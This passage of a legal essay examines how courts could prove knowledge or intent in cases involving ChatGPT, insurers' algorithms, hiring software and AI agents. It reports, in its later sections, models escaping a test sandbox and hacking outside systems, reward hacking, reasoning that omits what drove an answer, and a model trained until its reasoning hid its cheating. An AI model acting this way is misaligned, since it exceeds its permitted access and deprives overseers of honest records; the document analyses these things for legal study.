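The amended complaint relies more heavily on OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, in which it told the model to give users who raised mental health "a space" to feel heard, to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 OpenAI also left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and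 covered it in a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". The parents allege that OpenAI made both changes to keep users talking.

Their lawyers' summary sheet, *News Alert* (2025), announced that this changed the legal theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". But according to TIME (2025), the lawyers will have to prove only that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which is recklessness in the sense used here. The complaint seeks punitive damages for "conscious disregard". Its main claims are for negligence and defective design, neither of which requires intent. The claim closest to requiring intent is for unfair competition, and it cites the California crime of deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide.

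The rule changes are exactly dated and are good evidence that OpenAI thought about how its model should respond to suicidal users. They are weaker evidence of why it changed the rules. The 2022 rule covered content that promoted or depicted self-harm, and the complaint stretches this to cover any discussion of suicide. A company could also make such changes because it believes that abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person is dangerous. The later rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. To prove the motive they allege, the parents would need drafts, messages or test results that connect the new wording to the time users spent in the app.

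Test records might also prove knowledge. In that same blog post, OpenAI wrote that "we have learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. It did not say when it had learned this. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on one of OpenAI's tests about self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after the death. An internal validation record from before April with a similar result could prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness. If nobody had run the longer test by then, the parents have a strong argument for carelessness and a weaker one for recklessness.

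#### OpenAI's answer

In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he had also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. When his parents added the claims about the rule changes, an OpenAI spokesperson told Futurism that minors deserve strong protections and that the company had safeguards such as showing crisis hotlines.

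The 100 referrals OpenAI cites in its defence count against the idea that it did not care, because somebody had trained the model to make them. They also count against the idea that its software missed the danger. But like the flags, they do not show that a person knew about the danger, so the parents still need other evidence of that.

No court has yet decided what the flags prove. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI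 argues, a service. If OpenAI wins, the families will lose their strict product liability claims and depend more on proving what the company knew or should have known.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, and nobody disputes that people at the company reviewed the account.

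In a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the shooter's account. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

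The letter is good evidence that employees read the conversations and considered the danger to others, but it does not show that they thought an attack was likely. If the reviewers honestly concluded that the user was not planning anything imminent, that would suggest negligence at most, whatever happened later. If they thought the danger was real but the written threshold kept them from reporting it, a claimant could argue that whoever wrote or applied the threshold was reckless.

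O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account today. Rule 407, which keeps later safety measures from jurors, may not help OpenAI, because the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter and so may have adopted the new ones before the shooting. The plaintiffs could also ask whether anybody went back to the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old threshold.

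#### The dispute over who decided

Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to contact the Canadian police, and company leaders decided against it. According to IBTimes UK, one lawsuit alleges that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended a referral. The difference matters because one would expect reviewers to disagree in a hard case, whereas leaders who rejected a unanimous warning would need a very good reason.

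Seven victims' families sued in a federal court in California in April 2026, and Edelson PC (2026) lists aiding and abetting among their claims. Thirty more people sued on 2 September. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and advised telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that they also allege Altman ratified the decision. They plead Lehane's part only "on information and belief".

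OpenAI rejects this account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), Altman has apologised in a public letter to the town for the failure to alert the police. The apology shows regret in 2026 but is weak evidence of what he knew in June 2025.

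The review file could resolve most of this, since it should show who opened the account, what each reviewer recommended, who received the recommendation and who closed the case. If a company officer rejected a written warning, for whatever reason, that would be the plaintiffs' best evidence of conscious disregard. If a mid-level manager applied the threshold and nobody senior saw the file, the claim for punitive damages would be much weaker.

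The aiding-and-abetting claim looks harder to prove, even on the plaintiffs' version of the facts. OpenAI knew far more about this user than the companies in *Taamneh* knew about the nightclub gunman, but it banned the user's account, which weighs against finding that it took part in the shooter's plan. The second account gave the shooter more access, but OpenAI says nobody there knew of it until after the attack. Negligence fits the facts better. OpenAI has asked the court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that many of the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

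The human review also limits what OpenAI can argue. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI contends that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In the Canadian cases, it can still argue that it did not foresee the attack, but it has conceded that people reviewed the account and asked whether to call the police.

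### A reviewer who overturned the flag

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman suing under a pseudonym says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her while he stalked her. According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The complaint alleges that a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, called the deactivation a mistake and restored access, putting her in more danger. The account contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting.

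On these allegations, a human reviewer had every opportunity to know. But the complaint alleges only that the account contained those conversations, not that the reviewer opened them. The woman did not have the chat logs when she sued. She relied on reports he had sent her, his own descriptions, and emails with OpenAI on which he had copied her.

What the reviewer was told to check also matters. A reviewer asked only whether a user was trying to build a weapon of mass destruction might correctly conclude that he wasn't, without considering whether he was stalking anybody. The file would then show that the reviewer corrected a false positive but missed a different danger, which looks like a fault in the review procedure. A record of which chats the reviewer opened, for how long and with what instructions would distinguish such a fault from a decision to ignore a threat.

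The woman's report may be better evidence of knowledge. In November 2025 she told OpenAI that the user was stalking her and using ChatGPT to do it. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and then did nothing. If so, someone there knew the names of the victim and the person endangering her without relying on a classifier. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with a November acknowledgement, unless the company means the man's release from a mental health facility or some other later development. Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the woman's lawyers the chat logs, access to which is often disputed.

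Companies could respond to such cases by reviewing less, for the same reason that deployers may avoid testing. They also face pressure from people who don't want strangers reading their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about privacy because outside reviewers read millions of chats. O'Leary had written earlier that OpenAI tries to detect serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority of users. A privacy policy adopted before any particular danger arises is a respectable reason not to review chats, but a manager who stops reviews because the reviewers keep finding threats comes much closer to wilful blindness.

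### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In the cases above, people read too little or disagreed about what they had read. In others, the records suggest that review hardly took place. The best-documented example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency launched in October 2013. It used fixed rules rather than machine learning to compare what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have hidden income.

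When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If no reply came within about ten days, the software issued a fraud finding. The state then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Fraud requires an intentional false statement, so the state was inferring intent from claimants' silence, and no official considered whether that inference was fair.

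The agency later re-examined a first batch of 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that, in a larger review, 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the lower figure does not prove that human review halved the errors. But a 44 per cent error rate among fraud accusations suggests that many of the staff involved exercised little judgment. The agency rechecked whole groups of cases, not only those in which people had complained, so these figures are true error rates.

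The review records date from after the harm, so to prove that officials consciously disregarded the risk in 2014, a claimant would need records from that year, such as the share of findings that judges were overturning on appeal or a warning from staff. The claimants did not need that proof in the main state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which concerned due process. The agency argued that they could not claim damages under the state constitution when other remedies were available. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

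### Seconds per denial at Cigna

Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported in 2023 on how doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected claims. A program called PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent mismatches to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50 at a time.

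Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx only matches codes, involves no artificial intelligence and speeds up payment, and that the review happens after treatment. The average review time is also less damning if a doctor has already considered whether, say, a vitamin D test is necessary for a given diagnosis and is applying the answer to 50 identical claims. But in that case the decision was made when somebody wrote the list, and the doctor's signature adds no further judgment.

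A doctor who rejected a claim for a test after 1.2 seconds almost certainly did not know that the patient needed it, so the timing record helps her against a charge of knowingly rejecting a valid claim. The same record is much more damaging to the managers who designed the procedure, because they knew that no doctor could read a file in that time. If the company told patients that a doctor had reviewed their claims, the timings would be evidence that those managers knew the statement was misleading.

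*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is a lawsuit that patients brought in California. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue because the patients had plausibly alleged that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. That claim depends on what the plans required, so the patients can win it without proving that anyone at Cigna meant to cheat them.

### Reversal rates at UnitedHealth

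The dispute over UnitedHealth, another insurer, does involve a predictive model. The model, nH Predict, compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will need nursing home care. The estates of two patients filed a class action in Minnesota in November 2023, and other plaintiffs joined later. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, that only about 0.2 per cent appeal, and that UnitedHealth relies on the low rate of appeal. The company says that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

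The figures do not support the plaintiffs' claim that the model's error rate is 90 per cent. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 of those reversed. The other 99,800 might all be right or all be wrong, so the number of wrongful denials could be from 180 to 99,980. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the error rate lower among the other denials, although many very ill patients with strong cases may be too weak to appeal.

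The reversals are better evidence of what managers should have asked. Someone who learns that 180 of 200 appeals succeeded has an obvious reason to check a random sample of the denials that were not appealed, which would be inexpensive. If no one at UnitedHealth saw the figure, the failure to check was at most careless. If a manager saw it and rejected a proposal to check such a sample, a claimant could argue recklessness or wilful blindness, and the low appeal rate would supply a financial motive. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed, but dismissed the others because federal Medicare law displaced them.

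Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the subsidiary that ran the tool had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. When records show that reviewers seldom departed from a model's estimates, that normally suggests the estimates are good. But if reviewers expected trouble for departing from them, their agreement isn't evidence that the estimates suited the patients, and the instruction is evidence of what the company wanted.

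## Prompts and agent transcripts as evidence of what a user wanted

The instruction that STAT reported at UnitedHealth's subsidiary is useful evidence because managers put into words what they wanted from their staff. A prompt, the text a user types into a chatbot, usually also states what the user wants, and most services store it with the reply and the time. A lawyer can read these requests in order, much like letters to an accomplice, although the chatbot cannot testify.

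A manager at the bank who types, "Which inputs would cut the number of customers from the east side without mentioning where anyone lives?" comes close to confessing to masking, the disguised discrimination that Barocas and Selbst describe. But a compliance officer might type the same question to find out how easily a colleague could do it. Their next actions would probably distinguish them, such as the manager sending the list of inputs to the engineers and the officer writing a memo warning about it.

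### A chief executive asks ChatGPT for a way out

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), the Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, had this kind of evidence about Krafton's chief executive, along with a record of what he did next. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* in 2021 for $500 million. It also promised to pay the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of studio revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total of $250 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could fire them only for cause.

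In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that the sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought he had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June a colleague, Maria Park, warned him that firing the three for cause would probably not get rid of the payment. Kim consulted ChatGPT, then complained to Park that it was starting to say the payment would be difficult to cancel.

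Kim set up a task force, "Project X", at ChatGPT's suggestion, to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, the reply included a "pressure and leverage package" and advice to lock down the rights to publish the game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Kim passed the reply to his head of strategy, Richard Yoon, and Krafton followed most of the advice over the next month. On 1 July it fired the founders and Gill, giving as its only reason that they meant to release the sequel too early.

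Krafton dropped that ground after the case began and argued instead that the founders had hidden their semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded masses of company files. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and that the downloads, though wrong, were an attempt to protect the studio's work. She called the new reasons pretextual, gave Gill his job back and extended the period for earning the payment. She left any damages for a later stage.

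The ChatGPT conversations played a narrower part than headlines about the case might suggest. A breach of contract does not require a guilty mind, but Krafton's motives mattered because it had learned of the downloads only after the firings, so it had to prove that it would have fired the three for the downloads alone. Evidence that its chief executive had spent June looking for a way out of the payment made that hard to believe. Will had plenty of other evidence of this, including Yoon's message to Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover" and Kim's reply, "Set a date." She could probably have reached the same result without the ChatGPT conversations.

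The phrase "pressure and leverage package" was also ChatGPT's, not Kim's. A user who asks for options has not chosen a ruthless one just because the model offered it. What ties Kim to the strategy is that he forwarded it and his company then carried out most of it. Replies can also be evidence of what the user had read. If a claim required proof that Kim knew the payment was binding, ChatGPT's answer that the payment would be difficult to cancel would count against him, much as a warning email would.

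The prompts were easy to attribute to the company because the person typing them ran it. An operations manager at the studio had received an automated alert about Gill's downloads in early June, but Will declined to treat Krafton as knowing what a mid-tier employee of a subsidiary knew.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. The court knew about that chat because he had complained to Park about it on Slack.

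### Chats typed after the investigation began

The court could see Kim's chats partly because no lawyer was involved in them. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from the other side. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that privilege may not cover what executives type into a chatbot when they consult it on their own and not to get a lawyer's advice. A federal judge in New York ruled on a similar question a month before the Krafton decision.

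Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. His lawyers said he wrote them to set out what he might argue in his defence, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. He later shared them with his lawyers.

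In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read documents recording Heppner's chats with Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not protect them because Claude is not a lawyer and the chats were not confidential. The privacy policy that Claude's users accept allowed Anthropic to collect what they typed and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

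Rakoff indicated that the answer might be different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude could then resemble an expert assisting the lawyer. He also disagreed with an earlier decision in the same district that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction, so other judges may not follow him. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work a litigant had prepared with AI.

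The decision concerns only whether prosecutors may see the chats, and the chats may be weak evidence of intent. Heppner wrote them after the alleged fraud, when he had good reason to try out arguments. Someone preparing a defence might well ask, "What if I knew the accounts were wrong?" without having known it. The Singapore judges likewise gave little weight to Boonen's email because he sent it after the trades. A chat would be stronger evidence if it mentioned a fact only the guilty person could have known, or if it dated from the week of the transaction. Kim's chats were persuasive partly because he wrote them while he was still deciding what to do.

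### When the agent chooses the steps

A chatbot's user decides what to do with the text it produces, but an agent takes steps of its own. If someone tells an agent to order the cheapest printer ink, the instruction shows that he wanted ink. It is no evidence that he wanted the agent to lower the price with another customer's discount code, even if the agent did so.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American decision on who is responsible for an agent's visit to a website. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for a user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release, and the company again afterwards, that it would not allow such agents in its shop. Perplexity chose not to send the short identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer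 Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out, pending trial.

On 4 August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person". He concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

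That conclusion depended heavily on how Comet is built. The browser runs on the user's computer, which requests pages from Amazon and displays them. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers therefore never connect to Amazon's. The U.S. Supreme Court had already described access as entering a computer system, and under that definition only the user's computer accessed Amazon's. Smith took the clearest description of this arrangement from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and others. EFF later praised the ruling because, it said, users operate the tool and Perplexity does not.

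*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the primary issue as whether the agent was a "person" under the statute. But Amazon's argument did not require the agent to be a person. Amazon argued that Perplexity acted through the Assistant, as a burglar acts through a crowbar, because Perplexity's servers were directing it. That argument failed because of the route the data took. If the same agent ran in a browser on Perplexity's own servers, as some agents do on their makers' machines, Perplexity's computers would be the ones connecting to Amazon, and the panel's main reason for rejecting the argument would no longer apply.

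Smith acknowledged much of this. He wrote that the panel was not deciding whether Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to gain entry on a different record, or whether it could be liable in tort. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. He discussed California's similar statute more briefly. It also covers a person who "causes" access, which could describe a company whose servers direct the agent's next step, but the panel again named the user.

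Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling the tool "uniquely reckless", although the legal question is whether a person was reckless. Amazon argued that the panel had used the wrong standard of review, in an area with little case law, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) from the legal news service Mealey's. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the case continues in the district court.

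The panel never ruled on whose intent counts, because Smith's analysis ended at the question of access. Perplexity had argued that any intent the Assistant might have belongs to the user, because software has none "apart from what the user directs it to do". Amazon had argued that the Assistant's independent actions belong to Perplexity.

The result makes it harder to prove a state of mind, because the company that knew Amazon objected was probably not, in law, the one that entered. Amazon warned Perplexity, but on the panel's view the user entered, and the user may never have heard of the warnings. A shopper's request for paper towels shows that she meant to enter Amazon, but not that she knew Amazon objected.

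In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable after it caused messages to go out on Facebook and carried on despite a cease-and-desist letter. Smith distinguished the case because the judges there had assumed access. If Amazon can show on a fuller record that Perplexity did enter its systems, its main evidence of intent would be the two warnings, the missing identification, and any proof that Perplexity knowingly altered the Assistant's identifying text after Amazon blocked it, which the parties still dispute. Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address, and could say that a customer's browser has no duty to identify itself. That is a reasonable answer to the missing identification, but it would be a weaker answer to a deliberate change made to get past a block.

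The most useful evidence of a user's intent in an agent's transcript may be the agent's requests for permission. If the agent told her that getting a cheaper price required logging in to a stranger's account, and she clicked "continue", she knew it would log in to that account. If she had instead turned on a setting that lets the agent act without asking, she accepted some risk, but a court would need to know what she understood that risk to be. Someone who turns off permission requests to save time on grocery orders has not consciously accepted the risk that the agent will break into an account.

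### An intrusion that nobody ordered

A July 2026 incident involved no customer. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, one of them an unreleased internal research model. The models got out of their isolated test environment and entered both OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reported the company's statement on 22 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

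The difficulty is the reverse of the one Amazon faced. OpenAI built the models, ran them on its own systems and set the task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious party to have used it. But the hacking statute requires intentional access, even under its provision on recklessly causing damage, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. A negligence claim would fit better, and in California section 1714.46 would prevent OpenAI from defending one by arguing that the models had acted autonomously.

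A claimant who wanted to prove more than negligence would start with the instructions. OpenAI told the models to solve hacking exercises, so it wanted them to attack the test targets, but that is not a purpose to attack Hugging Face. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, stresses that nobody had told the models not to. A missing prohibition is poor evidence of purpose, since people rarely forbid what they haven't imagined. It would be stronger evidence if an engineer had proposed a prohibition and somebody had rejected it. A written ban would have shown that OpenAI took care, but also that it had foreseen the danger.

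The settings are better evidence because people chose them for a reason. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, since it is hard to measure a dangerous ability in a model that refuses to use it. This was a serious reason, and the isolated environment was meant to contain the risk. Whether the choice was reckless therefore depends mostly on how much the people who made it trusted that environment. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. A claimant would ask why nothing comparable was monitoring the test, and OpenAI could reply that it reached this conclusion only afterwards.

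Warnings would matter most. According to OpenAI, agents had communicated with one another in May in ways it did not expect. In early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Both events came before the Hugging Face intrusion, and someone who understood them and let the tests continue without tightening the controls would have consciously run much the same kind of risk. But a company writing after an incident can explain an earlier outage that baffled its engineers at the time. If the engineers blamed an ordinary fault, they had only a clue that they failed to follow up, which is closer to negligence. The outage tickets and messages from that week would show whether they understood the cause.

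OpenAI's report also describes reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, as a common problem in training and testing. Knowing that models often cheat is the kind of general awareness that was not enough in *Taamneh*. But recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not knowledge of a particular wrong, so general awareness counts for more here. It would still not show whether anyone thought the cheating might reach another company's computers.

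### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When an agent does something nobody ordered, this text looks like the best available evidence of why. It may show that the agent noticed a rule, considered a target outside the test, or mistook a real company for part of an exercise. Investigators can compare each passage with the action that followed. After the July incident, OpenAI's plans include closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, so the company evidently considers the text informative.

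*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to be careful about relying on a model's written reasoning. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. One kind of hint presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system, which a court would want to know about. Claude mentioned that hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

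The results come from models that are now old, answering questions easy enough that a model may not need to write much down. A long task, where the agent must keep track of its plans, probably leaves a fuller record. The study is still a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently. If the bank's model writes that it froze an account because of the new phone and the late hour, the text is fair evidence that those facts played a part, but weak evidence that the customer's surname did not. To rule out the surname's influence, someone would have to run the case again with a different surname.

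Developers can also make transcripts less reliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. A second model caught far more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model in training for writing down such plans. After enough of this training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

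Even a perfectly accurate transcript describes the system, not the people around it. If a human employee wrote, "The owner would object, but this is the fastest way," that would come close to proving the employee's knowledge. If an agent wrote it while running overnight, it would prove nothing about what anyone at the company knew, because no person had thought it or read it. An engineer who read the transcript at nine the next morning and let the agent carry on would have been warned, so she would have knowingly risked what it did after that, but not what it had done overnight. Whoever decided to let it run unwatched may still have to explain that decision.

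The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains its models not to write incriminating things. If the developer honestly hoped the training would stop the misconduct, the clean transcripts show at most a mistake. If its own tests showed that the misconduct continued, and it kept the training because the transcripts looked better, the messages in which it made that choice would be evidence of its state of mind.

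## Testing the model and counting its outcomes

Anyone who doubts a model's written reasoning can run the case again and see how the system behaves, sometimes without the company's permission. An outsider can also count the system's outcomes and compare how different groups of people fared. A claimant can use either method to show that a system treats people differently, but needs further evidence to show that anybody meant it to.

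### One application, two birth dates

In a counterfactual test, a tester runs the system again with one input changed to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose an employer's model scores job applications, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.80 or more. A candidate born in 1964 scores 0.73. The tester changes the year to 1984, leaves everything else alone, and gets 0.84. She missed the interview because of her birth year, and the tester can see that without understanding the model's internal numbers. If the second score had been 0.78, the employer would have rejected her either way, and someone who looked only at rejections would miss that the model had still marked her down for her age.

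A job applicant ran the best-known test of this kind. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to HR Dive's summary of the complaint, Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to be a tutor and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

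Pincus went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC sued in May 2022, alleging that iTutorGroup and two affiliates had programmed their software to reject women over 55 and men over 60 and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The companies denied the allegations and argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination statute does not protect. They settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting anything. The *Consent Decree* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York also forbids them to ask American applicants for a date of birth before offering a job.

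Accounts differ on how the age rule came to light. In *Beyond Explanation*, a survey of 168 legal cases about access to evidence, Stewart (2026) attributes the discovery to patterns in the software's combined output. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* points instead to a test by the applicant, Pincus. The parties settled before a planned second phase in which they would have exchanged evidence about the rejected candidates. The EEOC must have had some figures when it alleged 200 rejections, perhaps from its own investigation, but those figures showed the scale of a rule that Pincus had already exposed.

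One pair of applications is weak evidence, since a vacancy might open overnight, but the immediate rejection and the alleged rule's precision make that less likely. If the EEOC was right about the rule, there was little left to prove about intent, because somebody had to enter the age cutoffs of 55 for women and 60 for men. Those were China's retirement ages at the time for women in office jobs and for men, so whoever chose them may have been copying a familiar rule without ill will. A lack of ill will would not be a defence. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a battery maker had intentionally discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, even if it meant to protect their future children.

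The same test on a learned model could show that the birth date lowers the score, but not that anybody chose this, since the engineers may have included every field on the form without thinking about it.

### From a gap in the figures to an intention

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a practice burdens one group more than others without an adequate business reason, regardless of intent. Counting outcomes is the natural way to prove disparate impact. Courts also accept counts as evidence of intent, but they vary in how much they infer from them.

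In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on hiring counts and testimony to find that discrimination was a trucking company's regular practice. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, although Black and Spanish-surnamed employees made up about 9 per cent of its whole workforce. It had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 individual incidents. Once a court finds such a practice, it presumes that the company rejected each qualified minority applicant because of discrimination, and the company has to prove otherwise.

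*Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court treated the refusal's unequal effect as a starting point. Unless a pattern is so stark that only race can explain it, judges must also look at the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. The developer lost because it had not proved a discriminatory purpose.

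Those factors apply quite easily to software. If a company's model selects few older people for interviews, a claimant would want to know whether the company skipped its usual validation, or whether it added a new input soon after a manager complained about the age of recent hires. The low selection rate is a reason to look for records of such decisions, which supply the evidence of purpose.

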